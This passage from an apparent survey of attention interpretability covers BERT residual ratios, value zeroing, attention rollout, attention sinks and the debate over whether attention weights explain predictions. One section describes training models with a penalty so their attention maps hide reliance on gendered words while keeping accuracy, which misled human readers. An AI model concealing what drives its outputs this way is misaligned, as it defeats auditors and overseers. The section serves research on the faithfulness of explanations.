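(The example lands so close to BERT only because of the vector chosen for C.)

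Kobayashi and colleagues found several reasons for the low ratio. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices, taken over all heads, shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length. The heads also give much of their attention weight to tokens whose transformed vectors are short. Normalisation lowers the ratio a little further. Its division step scales both parts equally, so it cannot change their ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the effect to the learned factors, which are larger for the entries where the residual vector is large.

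In BERT's middle and later layers, the ratio is higher at masked tokens (19–30%) than on average (15–20%), which makes sense because the model has to infer a masked word from its surroundings. The ratio is 37% in the tiny version of BERT and 15% in the large one. But all 32 models in the study were BERT-family encoders. Most current language models normalise the input to each layer and leave the residual stream unscaled, so we can't apply the 18.8% figure to them.

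### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) objects to the ratio because the vector that the residual connection preserves already contains context from earlier mixing, so counting it as the token's "own" information understates the role of context. The objection is fair, but it concerns what the vector contains, and the ratio still measures how much one layer adds to that vector. The paper also objects that norm-based measures leave out the subsequent MLP, which can amplify or suppress the heads' output.

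Their alternative, value zeroing, measures how far a layer's final output at position $i$ depends on position $j$:

1. Run the layer normally and keep its output at $i$, after the MLP.
2. Set the value vector at $j$ to zero in every head, and leave all queries and keys alone, so that every attention weight stays the same.
3. Compute the layer's output at $i$ again.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

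Repeating this for every $j$ and rescaling the distances to sum to 1 gives a map that looks like an attention map. Step 2 distinguishes the method from deleting a token. Deleting A from the example would also raise B's weight, as shown earlier, whereas zeroing A's value removes only A's contribution.

If C's vector is (0, 2) and there is no normalisation or MLP, the example's output is (0.556, 2.090). Zeroing A rotates the output by 1.7 degrees, and zeroing B rotates it by 13.1 degrees. B's contribution is only about 7 times as long as A's, but its cosine distance is about 58 times as large, because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. The scores therefore exaggerate differences in the size of contributions.

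Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on BERT with sentences in which one word determines a grammatical choice. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They used half of their 4,276 sentences for testing. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, or 99% after further training on the task, so it must have been using the cue somewhere.

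The first evaluation measured how much of each method's score fell on the cue word. Value zeroing gave the cue word a larger share of its score than the other context-mixing methods did, across all layers. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

The second evaluation used a probe, a small classifier trained to recover "singular" or "plural" from the vector at the blank. If a layer draws on the cue, its output should make the number easier to recover. The third replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how far the probability of the correct verb fell. The table gives rank correlations with each method's scores, for BERT before and after the further training:

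| Method | With the probe's success, by layer | With the effect of blanking out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Lengths of contributions | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Lengths, with residual and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value zeroing scores best in each column, but the evidence is uneven. The first evaluation measures agreement with a linguist's expectations, although the design of the sentences makes those expectations unusually likely to be right. The probe comparison uses only the layers of one twelve-layer model. Blanking out tokens is the most direct test of faithfulness, and value zeroing reaches only 0.31 on it. This means it predicts the effect of removing a word better than the attention weights do, but still poorly.

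The same group found firmer support in speech recognition. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 French recordings containing words like "livre" and "livres", which sound the same. To spell such a word correctly, a model needs a cue such as the article "les". A spoken word covers about 19 of the model's audio positions, so the group zeroed the values at all of a word's positions together.

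Mohebbi and colleagues compared encoder-only models with Whisper, which has an encoder for the sound and a decoder for the text. In the middle layers of the encoder-only models, the cue contributed strongly to the ambiguous word. In Whisper, the audio of the cue contributed little, and the decoder relied mainly on the cue in the text it had already written. To check this, they silenced the cue in the recording. The encoder-only models lost much of their confidence in the correct spelling, while the Whisper models lost hardly any. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they blanked out the cue in the written text instead. Contribution lengths led to largely the same conclusions as value zeroing, but the attention weights were nearly uniform and did not show the difference.

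### Mixing over many layers

All these measures describe a single layer, but people reading an attention map usually want to know about the input words. We can crudely estimate how much of a word survives at its own position by treating BERT's average ratio, 0.188, as the share of information that each layer replaces. After twelve layers, about 8% of the original vector would remain, since $(1 - 0.188)^{12} \approx 0.08$. If the ratio were near one half, as earlier work had assumed, less than 0.1% would remain.

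Neither figure is a literal measure of information, because a vector's length isn't a quantity of information and a token's information can return to its position through other positions. Kobayashi and colleagues note that Brunner and colleagues showed in 2020 that the vector at a position in BERT is often still enough to identify the original token, especially in the shallower layers. In the later layers, the vector no longer represents that token alone.

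Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to follow the weights back to the input words. They first average the heads of each layer and account for the residual connection by mixing the weights half and half with the identity matrix:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices through the layers. It treats each weight as the proportion of information passed along, multiplies the proportions along each path and adds the products for all the paths. Attention flow instead treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow from the final position to each input token.

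In a small example, token B attends to token A with weight 0.9 and to itself with 0.1 in the first layer, while token C attends only to itself. In the second layer, C attends to B with weight 0.8 and to itself with 0.2.

| Credit to input token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention weight | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Flow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Halving turns C's link to B into 0.4 and B's link to A into 0.45. Rollout multiplies them to get 0.18, and flow takes the smaller, 0.4. The flow values sum to more than 1 because the algorithm runs separately for each input token and can use the link from C to B each time.

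Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, and compared each word's attention score with the effect of blanking out that word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a small version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, they instead compared the scores with the gradient of the output with respect to each input word. Those correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so rollout and flow barely improved on raw weights.

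Both methods treat a weight as a measure of how much a head passes on, which is inconsistent with the measured norms, and both ignore the MLPs. The half-and-half split is also unjustified, and the ratios measured in BERT are far below it. Even where the split is reasonable, multiplying attention patterns captures only information that heads pass on as values. In the induction example, "Aunt Sally laughed. Aunt", rollout would give the first "Aunt" a share of about 0.25, because the second head attends to "Sally" and the first head attends from "Sally" to "Aunt". The prediction depends on that "Aunt" through the key at "Sally", which affects where the second head attends. The second head doesn't pass on the information about "Aunt", so rollout's result would be sensible but based on a path that the model doesn't use.

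Later work kept the multiplication but changed what is multiplied. Two methods from 2022, GlobEnc and ALTI, multiply variants of the norm-based scores, and Mohebbi and colleagues used rollout to combine their own scores across layers for the blanking test. The original method is now used mainly outside language. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image classifiers with the same equal split, and notes that the resulting map does not depend on which class the model chose. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) studies it in regression models and warns that words such as "influence" refer there to the rollout calculation, not to exactly how the model's vectors change. For language models, researchers now more often intervene on the computation or trace features through it, as Kamath and colleagues do.

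### Attention sinks

Rollout has a further problem with language models that generate text. A causal mask lets every later position attend to the first token, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias both of their methods towards early tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found the bias in the attention weights themselves. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, they averaged attention in Meta's Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. Beyond the first two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. They named such tokens attention sinks.

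Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, called a head a sink head if the first token received more than 0.3 of its weight on average in texts of 64 tokens. In GPT2-XL 77% of heads were sink heads, compared with 92% in Llama-2-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. The figure for Llama-3-8B was still 91% on sequences of random tokens, so the pattern doesn't require meaningful text. The value vectors at the first token were much shorter than at other tokens. A value vector's length before the output matrix is applied depends on the choice of coordinates, so this is weaker evidence than BERT's transformed values, but it also suggests that a head can give a token a very large weight and write very little from it.

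One might expect that such a token could be discarded. Xiao and colleagues tried this on a book of 65,000 tokens, with Llama-2-13B limited to the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens:

| Tokens available | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model fails completely when its first tokens are removed, but it works almost as well as before when four line breaks replace them. The softmax explains how both can be true. Suppose that a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value of zero, and the other positions share the remaining 0.1. If the sink is removed, the other weights must sum to 1, so each grows tenfold and the head's output vector becomes ten times as long. Deleting a token can therefore change the output a great deal even when the token contributes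 nothing to it and zeroing its value would change nothing.

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the same constraint. When no position matches the query, the surplus weight tends to go to the first tokens, because all later positions can attend to them. Induction heads that find no earlier match behave this way, as do the BERT heads that attend to separators.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea by training small models, of about 60 million parameters, with different attention layers. In one version, they gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sinks moved to this key, with 73% of heads giving it more than 0.3 of their weight and none giving that much to the first token. Because its value was zero, the key contributed nothing to the output, however much weight it received. Prediction error was practically unchanged (3.72 against 3.73). When they instead fixed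 the extra value to a long vector, which the model could not easily ignore, the sinks largely returned to the first token.

Researchers also removed the constraint that attention weights sum to 1 by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each position separately. This cut the share of sink heads from 18% to 0.4%. When they rescaled the sigmoid's outputs to sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. In a model with a billion parameters, the sigmoid without rescaling cut the share from 45% to 2.5%, while the error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. This is good evidence that normalisation causes sinks, at least in part, though a billion parameters is small by present standards.

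Gu and colleagues also explain how the first token gets its high scores. They find that its keys in Llama-3-8B are short but lie at a small angle to the queries, and conclude that the angle matters and the length doesn't. This conclusion is less secure than the experiments with the extra key because, unlike those experiments, it relies on lengths and angles that depend on the arbitrary coordinates of queries and keys.

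*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that models benefit from writing so little because sinks protect against over-mixing. If every head in every layer had to blend in a substantial average of the context, the vectors at different positions would grow more and more alike. Dong and colleagues (2021) showed that in attention layers without residual connections, these vectors quickly collapse towards a single direction. A sink lets a head leave a position's vector nearly unchanged. The softmax explains why surplus weight has to go somewhere, and this account adds a possible reason why a model so often has a surplus.

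In the newest work on sinks, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that softmax transformers can't avoid them, with evidence from tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger. This doesn't conflict with Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models, because the claim is about softmax attention. The paper also cites a gated form of attention whose designers describe it as free of sinks.

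In attention maps of a language model with sinks, the brightest column often marks the token that contributed least. Rollout makes this worse. If every layer gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and the current token 0.1, rollout attributes more than 99.9% of the result to the first token after twelve layers. Hiding the first column and rescaling the rest doesn't fix this, because it makes a head that wrote almost nothing look as active as one that wrote a great deal. Plotting the lengths of the contributions keeps that difference visible.

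## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The argument that Jain and Wallace made against attention as a faithful explanation has four steps:

1. Weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
2. Very different weights should lead to a different prediction, since otherwise they would explain the same prediction equally well.
3. In recurrent classifiers the agreement is weak, and very different weights often give the same prediction.
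4. The weights therefore do not faithfully explain the predictions.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that faithfulness requires agreement, deny that it requires uniqueness, or dispute the experiments, and critics have done all three.

### Agreement with gradients and word deletion

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the input for that word changes slightly. The second is how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by each measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where a table cell has two figures, they are the averages for the two classes of text.

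| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Deletion, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), negative or positive | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

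A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 69% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups the figure is only 54% to 57%.

In the averaging encoder, the comparison model, each hidden state comes from a single token, and the figure exceeds 80% for the first three tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because recurrent hidden states mix words. If so, the correlation is low partly because a hidden state is a poor stand-in for its word, and the weight could still be a good guide to the hidden state's importance.

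Gradients and deletion are also open to question as standards. Deletion can underrate words when evidence is redundant. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either may change nothing, and the method will then rate both words as unimportant. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, so their gradients leave out a word's effect on where the model attends, though deletion includes that effect and gave similar results.

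Jain and Wallace defend their comparison by pointing out that gradients and deletion agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. They do not claim that either measure is the truth, and they admit that nobody can say how strong the correlation with attention should be. The gap also partly answers a statistical objection. A long text has many irrelevant words whose order is close to arbitrary, and these lower any rank correlation. But they should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletion, and the correlation for averaging encoders. Attention may still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, which τ over a whole text would not show.

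Wiegreffe and Pinter called this part of the work convincing and criticized other parts. According to Bibal and colleagues, however, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with several methods designed to explain predictions, found only slight agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement should not be a criterion. If the established methods disagree with one another, a low correlation between attention and one of them can't show which of the two is wrong.

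### Erasing the weights themselves

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether a larger weight marks a more important input to the attention layer. This let them avoid choosing an outside standard and dealing with the mixing of words in hidden states. They set selected weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final classification step again.

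Their main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors, and they erased weights only in the second step. In each text, they compared erasing the largest weight with erasing another chosen at random. Across four collections of reviews and questions, 8% to 12% of texts had a decision that changed when the largest weight was erased but not when the random one was. The reverse happened in fewer than 3%. When the random erasure had the larger effect on the output probabilities, the two weights were usually close in size. These results favour attention as a guide to importance.

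However, in 84% to 90% of texts neither erasure changed the decision, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is partly responsible, since any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport. They therefore also erased weights one after another, in different orders, until the decision changed. An order that starts with the weights the decision depends on should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer erasures than a random order. But ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight needed fewer than ranking by attention on more than half of the texts, in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder.

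The gradient has an advantage here because, unlike the weight alone, it depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. The lengths of the transformed values also showed this gap. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Their result is slightly harder to interpret because they rescale the remaining weights, so removing one input also increases the influence of all the others. Even so, this test is more direct than the correlations, and its result is less unfavorable to attention as an explanation.

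### Different weights, same prediction

The requirement of uniqueness fails for a simple arithmetical reason. In the recurrent classifier, the last layer multiplies the weighted sum of hidden states by parameters $\theta$. We can move that multiplication inside the sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, g_t\Big), \qquad g_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The number $g_t$ measures how strongly the hidden state at position $t$ favours the positive class. Suppose a text has three tokens, with $g$ values of 3, 3 and −1.

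| Attention weights | Weighted sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.6 | 0.93 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.3 + 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.6 | 0.93 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.45 |

The first two maps highlight different words but give exactly the same prediction. The example also behaves like most of Serrano and Smith's texts. Erasing the first token from the first row and rescaling leaves weights of 0.5 on both 3 and −1, so the weighted sum is still positive.

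Jain and Wallace searched for such alternatives in two ways. In the permutation test, they shuffled a text's attention weights 100 times, kept the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For the film review in which "waste" stands out, the median change was 0.006. The prediction also barely changed for many other texts, even though each had one large weight.

However, the median can miss large changes in the prediction. In the three-token example, two thirds of random shuffles leave the prediction at 0.93 and one third reduce it to 0.45. The median change is therefore 0, even though the prediction depends heavily on whether the large weight falls on the third token.

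In the adversarial test, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights furthest from the original that kept the prediction within 0.01, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.69, when the two sets of weights have no tokens in common. The first two rows of the table are 0.31 apart. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the original was close to the maximum. For the film review, it produced a map that highlights "was" instead of "waste", with the prediction still at 0.01. Jain and Wallace say that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

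Diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction substantially, and the search found no very distant alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are near-certain evidence, so the prediction falls sharply if the model does not attend to them. In the example's terms, $g$ would be large for those few tokens and low for the rest.

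The hidden states of these recurrent networks often seem to be very similar to one another, according to a finding by Mohankumar and colleagues cited in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020). If every $g_t$ were 2.6, any attention weights would give a weighted sum of 2.6. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained networks to keep their hidden states more distinct, erasing highly weighted states changed decisions more easily. Many of the alternative maps may therefore reveal more about the recurrent encoder than about attention.

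### Counting the alternatives

In the example, only the sum of three products had to stay the same. A transformer head outputs a vector, so changing its weights without changing its output means keeping many numbers the same. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different weights can still give exactly the same output whenever the text is long enough.

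Take a head that attends over $n$ positions from one query, with value vectors of $d$ entries. Add a change $\delta_j$ to each weight $A_j$. The head's output stays the same, and the new weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\, v_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

The left-hand condition is $d$ linear equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the right-hand condition is one more. There are $n$ unknowns. By linear algebra, the solutions form a space of dimension at least

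$$n - d - 1$$

The new weights must also not be negative. Since the softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, we can always shrink $\delta$ until this holds. With 64 entries per value, as in BERT-base, alternatives always exist for texts of at least 66 tokens. A text of 179 tokens allows at least 114 independent changes, and one of 512 tokens at least 447. In the three-token example, $d$ is effectively 1, and the only change available moves weight between the first and second tokens.

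These alternatives leave the prediction exactly the same, because the head writes the same vector and every later layer therefore computes the same result. Jain and Wallace's search, by contrast, accepted small differences in the prediction. But the proof doesn't show how different the new map would look. If $\delta$ reduces a weight that is already close to 0, $\delta$ must be tiny. Brunner and colleagues note that when one position holds all the weight, there may be no alternative. The theorem shows that the weights are not unique, but searches like Jain and Wallace's are still needed to find out whether the differences are large enough to mislead a reader.

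To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the component of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, the first two rows have the same effective attention, about (0.41, 0.41, −0.14). These numbers give the same weighted sum of 2.6, but include a negative value and do not sum to 1. On Wikipedia passages, effective and ordinary weights were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The large average weight on BERT's separators in the middle layers disappeared under effective attention, which is consistent with those tokens having short transformed values. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticises effective attention because it is no longer a set of proportions, and proposes a different projection that is unique and a probability distribution.

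Effective attention is unique, but it describes the weights needed to produce the output, which can differ from the weights the head used. The head in the first row multiplied the first token by 0.8 and the second by 0.1, yet effective attention treats the two alike. Anyone with access to the model can read the actual weights directly, without inferring them from the output.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise the different objection that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Scores are computed from dot products of queries and keys with $d_k$ entries, so the table of scores for a text, with one row per query, has a rank of at most $d_k$. To produce given weights, the scores must equal the logarithms of those weights, apart from a constant added to each row. They took film reviews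 of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights for each, all of which met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. All of these tables required scores with a rank above 64, which the head could not have computed.

This shows that randomly chosen alternatives are usually out of reach, but not that all of them are. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests but still not unique in general. The rank limit also applies to the table's rows together. A single row always satisfies it, and someone asking about one prediction may care about only one row.

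Bhardwaj and colleagues propose shortening the keys, which reduces the number of tables of attention weights that a head can produce. Accuracy on film reviews was 80.3% with the usual 64 entries per key and 88.4% with one. They present this as evidence that weights can be made identifiable without losing accuracy. It may equally be a sign that classifying film reviews requires very little from the attention mechanism.

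### Weights that a trained model produces

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two replies to the uniqueness requirement. One is that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model. A trained component computed them, and the other layers learned alongside it. Jain and Wallace substituted new weights by hand, separately for every text, and never showed that any single model would produce them. (They had themselves noted that the attention component might rate their alternative weights as unlikely.)

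The other reply is that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. Because a binary classifier reduces 179 weights to a single number, many sets of weights give the same number. Finding other weights that give the same prediction does not show that the model didn't rely on its original weights.

According to Jain and Wiegreffe's joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), Jain accepted in an online reply that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

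Wiegreffe and Pinter followed their replies with four experiments. In the first, they tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every hidden state equal weight. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
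|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia, chronic or acute | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention makes almost no difference on the last two tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later experiments. If a model performs as well with uniform weights, changing its learned weights is bound to have little effect. Jain and Wallace found their weakest correlations, and so their most striking figures, on 20 Newsgroups, where the weights hardly matter.

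The choice of task may matter more widely. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found attention dispensable when the input is a single text, but not in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. In those tasks, altering the weights seriously reduced performance, and the weights appeared to agree with measures of importance. Jain and Wallace's results for paired texts are less encouraging, with correlations between attention weights and gradients of about 0.4 for sentence pairs and only 0.20 for questions about news articles.

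Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same classifier from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies when no one tries to change it. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. For hospital records without diabetes, they varied widely between runs, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different alternative weights there. But this variation is also a problem for treating attention as an explanation, since models that differ only in their starting values can yield quite different explanations.

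Their third experiment met the demand for a real model. They trained an adversary to match the predictions of an ordinary classifier while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, the training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the ordinary classifier. The first term measures the difference between their predictions and the second the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. One set of parameters had to work for every text, so the adversary had much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search.

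It still largely succeeded. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the ordinary model, and its attention weights diverged from the ordinary model's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think the earlier search greatly exaggerated how easy it is. Manipulation was harder on Diabetes, where an adversary with a similar divergence (0.646) fell to an F1 score of 0.690.

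The last experiment tested whether the alternative weights are as informative as the ordinary ones. It used a diagnostic network that processes each word separately and then averages the results using weights supplied from outside. The network can't pass information between words, so the weights help it only if they select words that are informative by themselves.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
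|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic network did better with the ordinary classifier's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the ordinary weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. On anemia they were just as good, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few highly predictive words that the adversary could not avoid. The adversary's weights also differed less from the ordinary ones on that task. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because that adversary had already become a worse classifier. IMDB is the better comparison because the adversary classified as well as the ordinary model there, but its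 weights were still poor guides.

This experiment shows that ordinary training tends to put attention weight on informative words. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on those words. A recurrent network can carry the information in "waste" to the hidden state at "was", so an adversary that attends to "was" may be using that state. Its attention map would be useless to the diagnostic network but accurate about which hidden states the adversary used.

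Grimsley and colleagues (2020) went further than Wiegreffe and Pinter. In Bibal and colleagues' summary, Grimsley's group argued that attention weights alone cannot give a causal explanation because nobody can isolate their link to the output from the rest of the model. That seems too strong, because replacing the weights while holding the hidden states fixed is a well-defined intervention. Researchers disagree about what its result means for a model that would never have computed those weights.

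### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered someone who wants a misleading map. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_j\Big)$$

The penalty is 0 when the forbidden words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. The resulting models compute their own attention weights in the normal way, so the objection that nobody trained them to produce those weights does not apply.

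One task was to identify the gender of a biography's subject, and gendered words such as "he" and "she" were forbidden. Another was to tell surgeons from other physicians, in data the researchers had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. A third was to identify the sentiment of a film review with an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence attached, and every word of the review was forbidden. The table compares models with and without the penalty. For BERT, the attention figure is the largest share of any head's attention that fell on the forbidden words.

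| Model and task | Accuracy with the words removed | No penalty: accuracy, attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy, attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, gender | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.001% |
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.7%, under 0.01% |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.4%, under 0.001% |
| Recurrent, sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 61.0%, 0.07% |
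| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.2%, under 0.001% |

In four of the five rows, the model kept its accuracy while its attention to the forbidden words fell to almost nothing. The models must still have been using those words, because accuracy was lower without them. That difference in accuracy is small for occupations and very large for gender. Only the recurrent sentiment model lost much accuracy, perhaps because it was too small to stay accurate while keeping its attention off the forbidden words.

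To find out how the simpler models managed this, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gendered words to exactly 0 after training. The recurrent model still identified gender correctly in over 99% of biographies, so its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring hidden states. A model that attends directly to word embeddings cannot do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Training had made its embeddings of the gendered words much longer, so they still made a sizeable contribution when multiplied by a tiny attention weight.

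They then showed three graduate students maps from the occupation models, using 50 biographies for each type of map, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention maps and for none with the manipulated maps. When they rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary maps scored 3.00 and manipulated maps 2.67. Maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored only 1.00, because they usually highlighted a single uninformative word. Three readers are very few, but their answers were nearly unanimous, and the manipulated maps are a clear case of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

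The same results partly support ordinary attention as an explanation. Without the penalty, the recurrent occupation model gave half its attention weight to gendered words, and readers correctly suspected a bias. The maps failed only after the model was deliberately trained to make them fail. This is unlikely to affect a developer studying their own model, but it is a serious problem for a regulator or auditor who can't check how a company trained its model, because they can't treat a map free of gendered words as evidence that the model ignores gender.

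### Methods designed to measure importance

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention for this purpose at all. In most of the papers, they observe, the aim is to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, were designed for exactly that. One of the simplest multiplies a word's embedding $x_i$ by the gradient of the output $f$:

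$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Multiplying it by the embedding estimates how much the actual word contributed. Other methods average the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one, pass the output's value back through the network layer by layer, or blank out words one at a time.

These methods usually follow the whole computation from word to prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. They can also assign negative values. In the three-token example, applying the formula to the hidden states with the weights held fixed gives 2.4, 0.3 and −0.1, so the third token counted against the positive class. The methods need little computation, typically one backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by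 comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

Attribution also has the uniqueness problem. For the second row of weights in the example, the same formula gives 0.3, 2.4 and −0.1, although the prediction is identical. If the existence of alternatives disqualified attention, it would disqualify this method too. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge other weaknesses. Blanking out a word produces a text unlike any in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Some attribution methods have also proved unreliable, and a list with one number per word cannot show how words act in combination. Their argument that attribution suits the purpose better still holds, even though no method gives a complete explanation. They also consider the role of attention inside a model worth studying for its own sake.

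Bibal and colleagues answer that a model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also explain its predictions. They add that the dispute has prompted work on making the weights more faithful. For instance, some researchers have strengthened the link between each hidden state and its own word, and others have trained attention to match words that people marked as important. The second approach makes an attention map more plausible, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it does not by itself make the map faithful.

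By December 2023 the two sides largely agreed. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both teams had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions and that both had found alternative weights, with varying success. They concluded that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and model. This claim is more modest than either 2019 title suggests, and it fits the evidence better. Attention explained predictions well for diabetes, where a few words determined the prediction and the attention weights were necessary for the model's performance. It explained them badly for newsgroup posts, where the weights were unnecessary.

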